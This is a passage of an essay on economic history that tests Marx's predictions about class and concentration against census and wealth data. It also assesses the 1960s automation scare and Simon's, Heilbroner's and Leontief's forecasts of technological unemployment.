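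Bernstein compared firm sizes in the German censuses of 1882 and 1895. Employment rose by 67 percent in firms of six to ten people and by 82 percent in firms of eleven to fifty, while the population grew by 13.5 percent. Employment in large firms rose slightly faster, by 89 percent, but they mostly grew alongside smaller firms rather than replacing them. Bread factories made good profits, for example, but small bakeries survived because people bought their bread nearby. Bicycles had created work for new repair shops. Medium-sized farms were becoming more common in Germany, and the number of very large farms in Britain fell between 1885 and 1895.

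### Kautsky and Luxemburg reply

Karl Kautsky, the party's leading theorist, answered with the same German censuses. In *La doctrina socialista*, the Spanish edition of his reply, he calculated that firms of up to five people employed 59 percent of the industrial and commercial workforce in 1882 and 46.5 percent in 1895.

The two men also disagreed about how much employment in these small firms had grown. Bernstein's table shows growth of 24 percent, while Kautsky's shows 10 percent, less than population growth. Bernstein seems to have left out people who worked alone, whose number fell from about 1.88 million to 1.71 million. He did mention that the very smallest businesses were declining, but leaving them out of the table overstated the growth of small business.

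Shops and inns accounted for the entire 10 percent increase. Without them, employment in small firms fell by about 55,000. Kautsky thought many of them belonged to needy families, with the wife running the business to supplement her husband's wage. Innkeepers often depended on a brewery that supplied their beer and equipment on credit. The census also counted tailors who sewed at home for a capitalist as independent businesses, though Kautsky considered them among the worst-paid wage workers.

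This is a good criticism of the census, since legal independence can hide something close to employment. But Kautsky could then count small firms that closed as evidence for Marx, and new ones as disguised poverty. He would have needed data on small owners' incomes and debts to test the argument, and he admitted that he had no German figures at hand on how far retailers depended on big capital.

Rosa Luxemburg, a younger Marxist, argued in *Reform or Revolution* that the theory never required small firms to disappear. In her account, small capitalists pioneer new methods and industries, large firms drive them out, and other small firms spring up elsewhere. She expected their decline to show instead in the rising capital needed to enter an established industry and the shrinking time small firms had in a new one before large firms arrived. Economists could measure both, but she offered no figures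 for either.

Luxemburg also objected to Bernstein counting each shareholder as a capitalist. In her view, the thread trust's 12,300 investors formed a single capitalist enterprise. She was right that production can be concentrated even when shareholding is scattered. But a forecast that society will consist of a few owners and a mass of workers is also about how many people own something, which is what Bernstein was trying to count.

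### "Testing Marx"

More than a century later, Bartels, Kersting and Wolf returned to this dispute with modern statistics in *Testing Marx* (2023). They assembled records for 28 districts and 544 counties of Prussia between 1874 and 1913. They used income tax tables to calculate the top 1 percent's share of income and, with other sources, capital's share. Their figures for business assets came from wealth tax records, and those for the average number of workers per firm came from business censuses. They also collected election results, union membership and a list of every strike from 1899 to 1905.

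A simple comparison of fast-growing and slow-growing counties could mislead, because something like a new railway could raise both investment and inequality. The three economists therefore used geology to isolate the effect of capital. Early industry grew near coal, but by the 1890s cheaper transport and electricity were helping it spread, and capital was growing faster in counties farther from coal-bearing rock. The economists predicted each county's capital growth from its distance to that rock, then checked whether counties with higher predicted growth had larger changes in inequality and firm size. This *instrumental variable* method assumes that distance from coal affected these outcomes only through the growth of capital. That is plausible but not certain, since counties far from coal were also more rural and could have been changing in other ways.

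The orthodox Marxists were right about inequality. Where capital grew one percentage point a year faster, capital's share of income rose by about 0.9 points more between 1895 and 1907, and the top 1 percent's share rose by about 0.7 points more between 1895 and 1910.

The results on concentration are mixed. Firms became much larger in both rural and industrial districts, as Kautsky had claimed, but they did not grow faster in districts where capital grew faster. However, the capital figures leave out corporations, which were common in heavy industry, and the census counted each workshop of a large firm separately. The lack of a link between capital growth and firm growth therefore deserves less weight than the growth in firm size itself.

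The political prediction was the least accurate. In industrial districts, the SPD's average vote share rose from under 10 percent in the 1870s to over 30 percent in 1912, but the party gained less in constituencies where capital grew faster. It gained more where unions grew more, and each extra percentage point of union membership was associated with about 1.7 extra points of vote share.

Bartels and colleagues also found that in years when a county had more successful strikes, its top 1 percent received a smaller share of income and its bottom 95 percent a larger one. Strikes in general had no such association. The pattern lasted about one more year and then faded, and the data cannot prove that the strikes caused it. It fits Bernstein's view that organized workers could improve their position without a revolution. But strikes work only while employers need the strikers, and sufficiently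 capable AI could reduce that need.

### From shopkeepers to salaried staff

Another table of German census figures shows why both sides could claim the middle. It covers industry and trade, and leaves out farming because officials changed how they counted farmers' wives and other relatives. The percentages come from the numbers in German History in Documents and Images' *Census Figures (1882–1907)*:

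| | 1882 | 1895 | 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 36% | 27% | 20% |
| Salaried employees | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Wage workers | 61% | 68% | 72% |

The number of self-employed people hardly changed, at around 2.9 million, while the workforce nearly doubled. The number of salaried employees, such as engineers, bookkeepers and office managers, rose almost fivefold to 1.2 million, though part of that rise came from the census moving foremen into this group after 1882. A new middle class of salaried staff was growing while the old middle class of small owners was shrinking as a share of the workforce.

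Both trends continued. Farming employed about four in ten American workers in 1900 and about one in fifty by 2000. About 10 percent of American workers were self-employed in 2015, including those who had incorporated their businesses. In Germany the figure is now below 10 percent. Self-employment did not decline steadily. George Steinmetz and Erik Olin Wright (1989) found that the decline had stopped in the United States in the early 1970s, and in Britain self-employment rose from 12 percent of workers in 2001 to about 15 percent before the pandemic. Still, Marx and Engels were right that most small producers, or their children, would end up working for someone else. They were less right about the reason. Competition ruined many small producers, but many others left small farms because towns offered better pay.

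The salaried group grew far larger than it was in the 1907 census. Professional and technical workers made up about 4 percent of the American workforce in 1910 and 23 percent in 2000, according to Ian Wyatt and Daniel Hecker of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Together with managers, they now make up more than 40 percent.

Marxists can reply that a salaried engineer is still an employee, who owns no factory and can lose the job. The sociologist Matt Vidal considers a version of this reply in *Was Marx wrong about the working class?*, using Wright's survey of six rich countries. Capitalists, defined as people who employ at least ten others, made up no more than about 2 percent of the labor force. Vidal counts ordinary workers and their supervisors as the working class, which made up 76 percent of the labor force in Sweden, 67 percent in the United States and 53 percent in Japan. He also points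 out that Marx expected large firms to need managers and overseers, as an army needs officers.

However, Vidal leaves experts and managers out of the working class, because they share employers' authority and have a large financial stake in the system. By this count, they are roughly 25 to 35 percent of the workforce, so the prediction that the middle would disappear was wrong. The middle would disappear by definition if surgeons and hospital cleaners were put in one class because a hospital pays them both. But the *Manifesto* also predicted that machinery would make workers' conditions and interests more alike, and a surgeon's are very different from a cleaner's.

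### Firms and fortunes

Marx's prediction that large firms would come to dominate was much more accurate. In Germany, establishments with more than fifty people accounted for 23 percent of employment in industry and trades in 1882 and 42 percent in 1907, according to *Concentration of Enterprise (1882–1907)*, published by German History in Documents and Images. In mining, the share working in establishments of over a thousand people rose from 33 to 58 percent. In the United States, Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann found that the largest 1 percent of corporations held about 70 percent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent in the 2010s. Small firms remain numerous, as Luxemburg expected, but they hold a very small share of corporate assets.

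Personal wealth became less concentrated for much of the twentieth century. Facundo Alvaredo, Anthony Atkinson and Salvatore Morelli (2018) used the estates people left at death to trace British wealth from 1895. The richest 1 percent owned roughly 70 percent of personal wealth before the First World War and around 20 percent by about 1980. The share held by the richest also fell in France, Sweden and the United States. To explain the decline, Thomas Piketty emphasizes the wars, inflation and progressive taxes that reduced large fortunes. Daniel Waldenström puts more weight on ordinary families buying homes and building up pensions.

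Since about 1980 the richest people's share has risen again in the United States, but economists dispute by how much:

- Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2016) estimated that the top 0.1 percent's share tripled, from 7 percent in 1978 to 22 percent in 2012. Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick (2023) put it at about 16 percent in 2016, partly because they assumed that rich people earn higher rates of interest, so that a given interest income implies a smaller fortune.
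- For the top 1 percent in 2016, Vidal cites an estimate of 40 percent, while Smith and colleagues give about 34 percent.
- Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin found little change in top shares over three decades once they counted future Social Security benefits as wealth.

Social Security gives people security in old age, but nobody can sell it or use it to control a company, so whether to include it depends on the question. In Britain and most of western Europe, the rise since 1980 has been smaller. Incomes in Germany also show no long-term trend toward two camps. The top tenth received about 40 percent of income in both 1871 and 2014, according to the American Academy in Berlin, and the top 1 percent received a smaller share in 2014 than in 1871.

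The prediction that personal wealth would become more concentrated was wrong for most of the twentieth century, and the recent rise in American concentration has not reached the level of Britain in 1914. But Marx was writing about capital used in production, and ownership of that has spread much less. The typical middle-class family owns its house but little or nothing of the firm it works for. Vidal notes that the richest tenth of American households own 84 percent of all shares, even counting pension accounts, and that 60 percent of households have less than $5,000 in shares.

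### Job polarization is a different claim

Economists also speak of *job polarization*, in which the share of employment in high-paid and low-paid occupations grows while the share in middle-paid ones shrinks. Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons (2014) studied sixteen western European countries between 1993 and 2010. The share of employment in middle-paid occupations, such as machine operators and office clerks, fell by about nine percentage points. The high-paid share rose by about six points and the low-paid share by about four. The economists attribute the shift mainly to computers taking over routine work, which had been common in middle-paid jobs.

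Job polarization resembles Marx's forecast in that a middle group shrinks and machines are partly responsible. But polarization concerns pay among people who mostly work for wages, while Marx's forecast concerns who owns capital. A bank that replaces forty clerks with ten programmers and thirty cleaners has polarized its jobs without changing who owns capital. Marx also expected the group at the top to shrink, whereas high-paid occupations grew more than low-paid ones. Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn (2022) dispute the pattern itself, arguing that American employment looks polarized mainly because researchers sort workers by their occupation's average pay, which hides large differences within each occupation.

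### The gravediggers

The *Manifesto* ends its account of the two classes by saying that the bourgeoisie produces its own "gravediggers", and that its fall and the workers' victory are "equally inevitable". No advanced industrial country has had the revolution it predicts. Workers took part in successful revolutions in Russia in 1917, but most Russians were peasants. Germany had a revolution in 1918, after losing a war, but the SPD's leaders steered it toward a parliamentary republic that left most industry in private hands.

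Vidal argues that critics have misread the gravedigger passage. The *Manifesto* was a short pamphlet meant to win recruits, and Marx and Engels would not have needed to urge workers to unite if unity was coming anyway. The gravedigger argument takes up about six pages of the *Manifesto* and three of the more than 2,000 pages of *Capital*, where Marx writes much more about the obstacles to revolt. He wrote that workers come to see capitalism's requirements as natural, and that they depend on it for their wages. In an 1870 letter, he described England's working class as split into hostile English and Irish camps.

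As Vidal says, Marx thought revolution would take organization and struggle. But people often campaign for a result they consider certain, so the call to unite does not show that "inevitable" was only rhetoric. In the three pages of *Capital*, Marx repeated that the revolt of the working class would grow as the number of great capitalists fell, and he quoted the gravedigger passage in a footnote. His followers also took the claim as a forecast. According to Hirsch, in *Valor de la fuerza de trabajo, salario y acumulación de capital*, both sides of the argument over Bernstein assumed Marx expected capitalism to end because workers grew more miserable. That is why rising wages caused a crisis in the party.

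Marx gave no date for the revolution, so his prediction is unfulfilled so far. He expected growing hostility between workers and owners to lead to it. That hostility did grow for a time, as seen in mass strikes and socialist parties across Europe, but it did not keep growing as firms got larger. The United States had nearly 300 strikes a year involving at least a thousand workers each in the 1970s, but only about fifteen a year in the 2010s, when its corporations were larger than ever.

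## Why did the automation scare of the 1960s fade?

By 1960, a century of rising wages had made Marx's forecast of impoverishment hard to believe in the United States, and people who feared machines worried mainly about jobs. Unemployment was about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War in 1953. It rose in each recession after that and never fell all the way back. In May 1961 it reached 7.1 percent, according to Conversable Economist. *Time* had already published "The Automation Jobless", which reported that many labor experts blamed automation for much of the unemployment and feared that new industries would hire too few people. The economy recovered, but unemployment still averaged 5.2 percent in 1964, according to the NBER, an economic research institute.

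Computers were new and spreading fast. Ben Seligman, research director of a retail workers' union, wrote in *Commentary* in 1964 that the country had 20,000 of them. He also cited an official estimate that new technology had removed over a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. Michael Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, reported that ten men could make as many engine blocks as 400 had in 1954.

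The losses were largest in mining and farming. Coal mine employment fell by 46 percent between 1947 and 1954, and the number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. These figures come from *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Congress created the commission in August 1964, after the Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower had considered several competing proposals for one in *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964).

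### The Triple Revolution memorandum

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent its memorandum to President Johnson in March 1964. Its signers included Harrington, Seligman, the chemist Linus Pauling and the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner. Within about a year, more than five hundred newspapers and magazines had discussed the memorandum, according to Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*.

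The committee argued that most people can buy goods only because they earn wages. When a machine replaces a worker, the economy can produce as much as before or more, but the worker falls back on benefits and buys less. Firms then sell less than they could make, so they lay off other workers. The committee thought this explained why there had been both idle factories and unemployed people for six years. It proposed guaranteeing every family an adequate income as a right, so that income would no longer depend on having a job. For the transition, it proposed public works, cheap housing and training an extra 100,000 teachers a year. Two signers, Robert Theobald and the auto worker James Boggs, objected that machines would take any new conventional jobs too.

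Four of the memorandum's claims are specific enough to check against official statistics:

| Claim in 1964 | Late 1960s | 1970s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private job creation has almost ceased outside services, and may soon cease there too | Private payrolls grew from 49 million in 1964 to 58 million in 1969 | 74 million in 1979 | Wrong |
| Black unemployment cannot be expected to drop substantially | Fell from 10.8% in 1963 to 6.4% in 1969 | Nearly 14% in 1975; about 11% in 1979 | Wrong for the 1960s, but the gains did not last |
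| Productivity growth, above 3.5% a year in 1961–63, will accelerate | About 2.5% a year | Little more than 1% a year from 1973 to 1979 | Wrong |
| A permanent jobless class is forming | People out of work for over six months fell from about 550,000 in 1963 to 130,000 in 1969 | 1.2 million in 1975 | Wrong nationally; partly right for some groups and places |

The figures for Black unemployment include other nonwhite workers, because the government did not yet publish a separate series.

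The claim about private jobs was based on a misleading count. The committee said that private industry, "through its own efforts", had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. Seligman's article gives a fuller breakdown for nearly the same period. Of the new jobs, 46 percent were directly in federal, state and local government, 19 percent came from government orders, 16 percent were in nonprofit institutions, 14 percent were part-time jobs created by private demand, and 5 percent were full-time jobs created by private demand. The committee's 200,000 matches only the last group, so it leaves out about 600,000 part-time jobs and everyone whose private employer was filling a government order. The period counted also starts in a boom year and includes two recessions.

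The forecast that private job creation would stop depended on computers being as effective in services as many experts expected. They were not, at least over the next fifteen years. Private employers added more than 9 million jobs between 1964 and 1969, while governments added about 2.5 million.

The committee also warned that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending. Defense spending fell from about 9 percent of national output in 1968 to less than 5 percent in 1979, while total employment grew by more than 20 million. Unemployment rose from 3.6 to 5.8 percent, less than doubling.

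The productivity forecast relied on three years of recovery from a recession. Output per hour usually jumps in such years, because firms have kept more staff than they need and can raise production before they hire. The sociologist Daniel Bell pointed to a longer record in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. Output per hour had grown about 2 percent a year between 1909 and 1947 and 3 percent a year since, but much of the acceleration came from farming, where surplus workers had left for the cities. In manufacturing, where automation was supposed to have its greatest effect, the postwar rate was 2.5 percent.

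The committee was half right about hidden unemployment. It argued that official figures missed people who had given up looking for work, that their number was growing, and that few would return. Instead, the share of adults working or seeking work rose from about 59 percent in 1963 to 64 percent in 1979, mainly because more women took jobs. But the share among men aged 25 to 54 fell from about 97 to 94 percent over the same period, and it has fallen further since.

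The country did not adopt the policies that the committee thought necessary to prevent economic and social disorder. Congress expanded training and antipoverty programs but never guaranteed an income. Even so, the economic disorder did not occur. There were riots in Los Angeles in 1965 and in Newark and Detroit in 1967, but employment was growing quickly at the time.

### Missing skills or missing customers?

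Economists in the early 1960s agreed that unemployment was too high and that technology was changing which workers employers wanted. They disagreed about whether more spending would put the unemployed back to work.

The labor economist Charles Killingsworth thought that increasing demand would reduce unemployment much less than the government expected. *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (Killingsworth 1979) defines structural unemployment as usually long-term joblessness caused by basic changes in the economy, such as new technology, industries that decline or move, and changes in the workforce. Killingsworth argued that the decline of farming and the growth of education, health care and research had "twisted" demand away from poorly educated workers and toward well-educated ones, and that workers had adapted too slowly. As evidence, he cited rising unemployment among the less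 educated and falling unemployment among the better educated. He predicted that if the government only increased demand, employers would run short of skilled workers and inflation would rise before unemployment fell to 4 percent.

Seligman was more pessimistic. Miners, meatpackers and auto workers had lost jobs in mature industries, and he doubted that those industries would ever sell enough to hire them back. He said that using a tax cut against this kind of unemployment was like lighting a match to Antarctica. He had little faith in retraining either. Of 65,000 unemployed people who enrolled in the main federal program in 1963, only 27,500 received training and 17,000 used it.

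Walter Heller, who chaired President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, blamed unemployment on weak demand. He argued that whenever the economy recovered, tax revenue rose faster than government spending, which drained purchasing power and cut the recovery short. In October 1963, he told a Senate committee that a large tax cut would by itself bring unemployment down to 4 percent. The council expected employers to train people once skilled workers became scarce, as employers had in the past. It supported retraining programs but did not expect them to help much until demand improved. According to Killingsworth, the tax cut was about a hundred times as large as the budget of the main training program.

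Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, examined whether unemployment had become more uneven, as it should have if technology was leaving particular groups of workers without jobs. Bell reports that Solow found no increase in the differences between regions from 1950 to 1960, and no change in how unemployment was divided among occupations and industries. A 1961 congressional staff study by Edward Kalachek found much the same for the workers who seemed most at risk from technology.

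Killingsworth replied that Kalachek had tested a theory nobody held. He said nobody had claimed that structural unemployment suddenly appeared in 1957, that demand was adequate, or that the victims of structural unemployment would fit neatly into the government's occupation and industry categories. The objection is fair, but it leaves education as the main place to look for evidence of Killingsworth's twist.

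The first unemployment figures by education supported Heller and Solow. In 1965, unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent among high school graduates, and only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. The National Commission explained this by picturing the labor market as a line. Employers put the workers they find most attractive at the front, often using schooling as a rough guide even when the job does not require it. They hire from the front and move further back as demand grows. A laborer near the end of the line may therefore seem unemployable in a slump but get a job in a boom without learning anything new.

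However, Killingsworth found that the number of less-educated men with jobs fell between 1965 and 1969. Both findings can be true, because a group's unemployment rate can fall as its members retire, die or stop looking for work, and the less educated were older on average. The falling rate shows that demand helped many of them but overstates how many new jobs they got.

Bell noticed that the structural theory had supporters on both the right and the left. Conservatives liked it because it implied that deficit spending would not help, while some on the left liked it because it implied that only drastic changes to the economic system would help.

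### "Technology eliminates jobs, not work"

The National Commission had fourteen members, including Bell, Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson. It sided with the demand explanation. Its central finding was that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It argued that machines determine which workers lose their jobs, but that total demand for goods and services mostly determines how many people are unemployed and for how long.

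The federal government was among the heaviest users of computers. Bell's article cites a survey of 1,325,000 employees in ten agencies, which found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them over three years. More than three-quarters of these moved to another post at the same level, and no more than 2 percent lost their jobs. The agencies had so much more work to do that they could use both the computers and the staff.

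The Commission expressed the general case as a rule. Total output equals output per hour, times hours per worker, times the number of workers. If productivity rises 3 percent while output stays the same, employers need about 3 percent fewer hours of labor. For unemployment to fall, the number of people with jobs has to grow faster than the number who want them, so

growth of output > growth of productivity + growth of the labor force − yearly fall in hours

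The Commission applied this rule to the years between 1953 and 1960, when output grew only 2.4 percent a year. It concluded that 0.4 percentage points more growth each year would have kept unemployment from rising. According to a footnote, this assumes that productivity would have grown no faster than it did. The following table compares that assumption with the Commission's figure for the normal postwar trend. The recorded productivity figure is inferred from the others.

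| 1953–60, percent a year | With recorded productivity growth | With trend productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Plus labor force | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minus fall in hours | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Output growth needed | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Actual output growth | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Shortfall | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The smaller figure is too optimistic. Productivity had grown slowly partly because the economy was weak, and it would probably have sped up if firms had been busier. The economist Arthur Okun estimated in 1962 that lowering unemployment by one percentage point took about 3 percent more output. By his estimate, preventing the rise in unemployment of about 2.7 points between 1953 and 1960 would have taken roughly 1.1 points more growth a year, nearly three times the Commission's figure.

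The Commission's conclusion still holds after the correction. Growth of 3.7 percent was readily achievable, since output had grown 5.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1953 and grew more than 4.5 percent a year from 1960 to 1965.

A more serious limitation is that the rule is true by arithmetic, whatever causes unemployment. Killingsworth could accept it and still argue that extra spending would raise prices instead of output because the available workers lacked the right skills. The rule also doesn't cover pay, a criticism Leontief made when he reviewed the Commission's report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He imagined a commission on horses, meeting in 1907, that projected from past trends that the employment of horses would grow steadily and calculated how much demand would be needed to sustain that growth. Soon afterward tractors arrived, and no amount of government spending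 could have kept the horses employed. For Leontief, the main question was how income would be divided between workers and owners once machines could do more of the work better and more cheaply.

The Commission hardly mentioned how income was distributed in its diagnosis, but it recommended that the government employ people who could not find other work and guarantee every family a minimum income. Its proposals were closer to those of the Triple Revolution memorandum than its rejection of the memorandum's forecast might suggest.

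### The Commission's picture of 1975

The Commission asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to project employment in 1975 on the assumption that unemployment would be 3 percent. The projections can be compared with the official figures published later:

| | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.2% | 3% (assumed) | 8.5% |
| Nonfarm payroll jobs | 58.2m | 75.9m | 76.9m |
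| Manufacturing jobs | 17.3m | 19.7m | 18.3m |
| Government jobs | 9.6m | 14.8m | 14.7m |
| White-collar share of employment | 44% | 48% | 50% |
| Blue-collar share | 36% | 34% | 33% |
| Farm share | 6% | 4% | 3.5% |

The bureau's projections of where people would work were very accurate. The economy had slightly more payroll jobs than projected, despite a severe recession. But the labor force had also grown faster than expected, and nearly 8 million people were unemployed.

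The bureau's most worrying projection was that nonwhite workers' unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate if they kept the same share of each occupation as in 1964. If they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, it would still be about two and a half times the national rate. The actual ratio was about 1.6, lower than in 1964. Nonwhite workers had entered growing occupations faster than the bureau assumed, although their unemployment rate was still much too high.

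The Commission wrongly assumed that officials would never again let demand grow slowly. They did so in 1974 and 1975, after an oil shock, partly to fight inflation. The Commission had said that if unemployment crept upward, public policy would be at fault, not technology. Its theory is hard to refute with unemployment figures alone, since any increase can be blamed on policy. Productivity figures provide a better check. If automation had been destroying jobs faster than before, output per hour should have grown faster, but its growth slowed sharply in the 1970s as unemployment rose.

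### The tax cut and the war

Congress passed the tax cut in early 1964, when unemployment was 5.4 percent. The rate fell to about 5 percent by the end of that year, and then to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965, faster than the Council of Economic Advisers had predicted. By early 1969 it was 3.3 percent. Newspapers had little reason to keep writing about workers who had lost jobs to automation, and many economists concluded that Heller had been right and Killingsworth wrong.

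Killingsworth objected that the tax cut was only one of several causes of the fall in unemployment. He estimated that by 1969 the Vietnam War had lowered the unemployment rate by 0.9 points, by putting young men in the armed forces and leading others to enroll in college. Larger work programs, together with a decision to count their participants as employed, lowered it by another 0.5 points, and further changes in definitions lowered it by 0.2. Together these account for 1.6 of the 2.1 points by which unemployment fell. Without them, the rate would have fallen only to about 4.9 percent.

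This is a strong argument against crediting the tax cut with the unemployment rate of 1969, but a weaker one for the first two years. Unemployment had already fallen 1.3 points by the end of 1965, when the armed forces were hardly larger than in 1964 and the big increase in military spending was just beginning. The first change in definitions may explain part of that decline, but probably not most of it.

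Killingsworth also pointed out that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defense industries. These jobs still support the view that spending could put the unemployed to work, because factories hired people to fill Pentagon orders. The draft also reduced unemployment, but it did so by removing workers, so its effect does not support that view.

The tax cut and the war were increasing demand at the same time, so the episode cannot show how much of the later decline in unemployment came from each. Programs that the fear of automation had helped to inspire may also have contributed. The episode also does not show that such low unemployment could last. Consumer prices rose 1.3 percent in 1964 and 5.5 percent in 1969, so Killingsworth was right that inflation would become a problem, although most of the increase in inflation came after unemployment had reached 4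 percent.

In July 1978, unemployment was 5.7 percent, almost the same as when Heller testified in 1963. By 1978, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers was calling for policies aimed at specific structural problems. Killingsworth took this as vindication, and it may have vindicated his theory as a whole, which had always included causes such as relocating industries and a changing workforce. The large number of young people and women looking for their first jobs fits that theory fairly well. But the 1970s offer little support for the narrower claim that machines were replacing workers at an accelerating rate.

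Commentators still use the episode to reassure people about AI. *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out* (Pethokoukis, 2026) suggests that it may hold a lesson for today's worriers, because unemployment is again low while fears of automation are rising. The parallel is loose, because the earlier scare grew when unemployment was stubbornly high and faded as it fell. Today's forecasts are mostly about what machines will soon be able to do, so low unemployment now does less to refute them. The 1964 experiment showed that more spending could create jobs that machines of the time could not do, but it did not test what happens when machines can do the new jobs too.

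### Simon and Heilbroner

Herbert Simon, a social scientist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, predicted in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man could do. He also predicted that people would stay fully employed.

Simon reconciled the two forecasts with the principle of comparative advantage, under which work should go to whoever is *relatively* better at it. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or make 4 repairs, while a person can process 2 invoices or make 1 repair. The machine is better at both. But in the time it takes to make one repair, the machine could process 25 invoices, while the person could process only 2. As long as machines are scarce, it is more productive to use them for invoices and leave repairs to people.

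*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) traces this argument to an essay Simon wrote in 1960 about the corporation of 1985. Machines had already replaced people as a source of power and in many repetitive tasks. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in solving problems flexibly, using their senses and hands, and walking over rough ground. Langlois judges that the essay's predictions held up remarkably well.

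Comparative advantage guarantees people useful work, but not good pay. Suppose a machine costs $8 an hour to run and makes four repairs in that time, while a person makes one. Each machine repair costs $2, so nobody will pay the person more than $2 an hour for repairs. That limit falls as machines get cheaper. Leontief's horses also had a comparative advantage in something, but the work was worth less than their feed cost.

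Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985 was wrong. Computers could calculate a payroll by then but could not clean a hotel room, and no machine today can do every kind of human work. His forecast of full employment was much closer. The number of employed Americans grew from 71 million in 1965 to 107 million in 1985, and the share of adults with jobs also rose. Few economists would call 1985's unemployment rate of 7.2 percent full employment, but it was not the mass joblessness that alarmists had expected.

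Simon deserves less credit for this than he seems to. He argued that people would stay employed even if machines could do everything people could. Machines never reached that point, so the growth in employment does not test his argument. People may instead have kept their jobs because the machines were not good enough.

Heilbroner reviewed Simon's book in March 1966 and raised a different objection. He agreed that higher incomes had created new demand so far, but doubted this could continue indefinitely. Simon expected average family income to reach $28,000, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000. In a passage that Akst quotes, Heilbroner calculated that the same growth rate would bring it to $56,000 by 2025 and $112,000 by 2045. He thought people would stop wanting more goods by then, if not long before, and that there would then be no new work for the people machines had displaced.

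Simon replied in The New York Review of Books in May 1966. Farms and factories had shed workers, he wrote, but the labor market as a whole had not. After fifty years of rapid technical progress, unemployment was below 4 percent and still falling. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. He asked whether Heilbroner would have trouble spending $14,000 a year in 1986, or $28,000 in 2006, and said he trusted people to think of ways to spend $112,000 too. He expected scarcity to be the world's real problem for at least two generations, and thought worry about automation distracted people from poverty, population growth and nuclear weapons.

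In *The Automation Bogy*, published in Dissent, he again made fun of the alarmists for predicting both that people would have too much to consume and that they would be too poor to buy it. But both can happen at once if the owners of machines have more than they want and the unemployed have too little. The Triple Revolution memorandum described much the same situation.

Families did find ways to spend their money, but they had far less than Simon expected. In 1966 dollars, average family income was about $10,000 in 1986, and in 2006 it was less than half the $28,000 he had predicted. Heilbroner's ceiling on demand may still exist at some higher level, since $112,000 in 1966 dollars is more than a million today, but nothing so far suggests that demand is close to running out.

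### What the alarmists saw correctly

National averages hid severe local losses. Seligman described how the carmaker Studebaker closed its plant in South Bend, Indiana, in December 1963 with one week's notice. The closure left 7,000 people without jobs, over 7 percent of the city's workforce. Coal miners often had it worse, because they had specialized skills and lived in isolated places with few other employers. Howard Bowen, who chaired the National Commission, wrote in his introduction to its report that Appalachia, where many of them lived, was "evidence of our failure to cope." Machines were only partly responsible for the lost mining jobs. Bell blamed much of coal's decline on competition from oil and gas. Much of the region's coal country is still among the poorest parts of the United States.

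The memorandum's strongest passage was about Black workers. Machines such as the mechanical cotton picker had pushed many Black families off Southern farms. They moved to cities just as factories were cutting the semiskilled jobs they could qualify for. The Commission found that many displaced farmworkers, held back by poor rural schooling and discrimination, had gone from rural poverty to an urban ghetto. In 1965, about 38 percent of nonwhite workers had only an elementary education, compared with 22 percent of white workers.

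The boom of the late 1960s helped these workers a great deal but did not end their disadvantage. Even in 1969, the nonwhite unemployment rate was about twice the white rate, and 24 percent of nonwhite teenagers in the labor force were unemployed. By 1975, their rate was about 37 percent, higher than the 30 percent that had alarmed the committee in 1964. Detroit, Chicago and other industrial cities kept losing factory jobs. The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued in *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987) that these losses were a major cause of concentrated joblessness in Black neighborhoods.

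Killingsworth was also right that demand was shifting toward educated workers, though the shift affected pay later than he might have expected. So many people graduated from college in the 1970s that the pay advantage of a degree shrank for a time. From about 1980 it grew rapidly, and men without a degree fell further and further behind.

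## What became of the end-of-work forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s?

By the early 1980s, Wassily Leontief was arguing that the long record of machines creating new jobs was no longer a reliable guide to the future. Earlier machines had mostly replaced muscle. He wrote in Scientific American in 1982 that solid-state electronics had produced machines that took over the functions of the human nervous system, in services as well as factories. If he was right, people who lost factory jobs could no longer count on finding office jobs.

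Leontief had made the economic argument three years earlier, in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979). He observed that machines had been displacing labor since the steam engine, but that workers had absorbed much of the loss by working shorter hours. The average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but was still 41.8 hours in 1977. Because hours had stopped falling while machines kept improving, he expected "voluntary" technological unemployment to become involuntary.

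He wrote that a million long-distance calls had once required several thousand switchboard operators, and thirty years later required a few dozen. A new $450 million copper smelter ran with fewer than fifty workers per shift. He doubted that more investment would solve the problem, because it would bring in the newest labor-saving equipment. He wanted the government to encourage a shorter working week and support family incomes.

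Leontief feared mass joblessness if the workweek did not get shorter. Weekly hours in American manufacturing stayed flat at around 41, but unemployment did not keep rising, and the mass joblessness he feared did not occur.

### The input-output study

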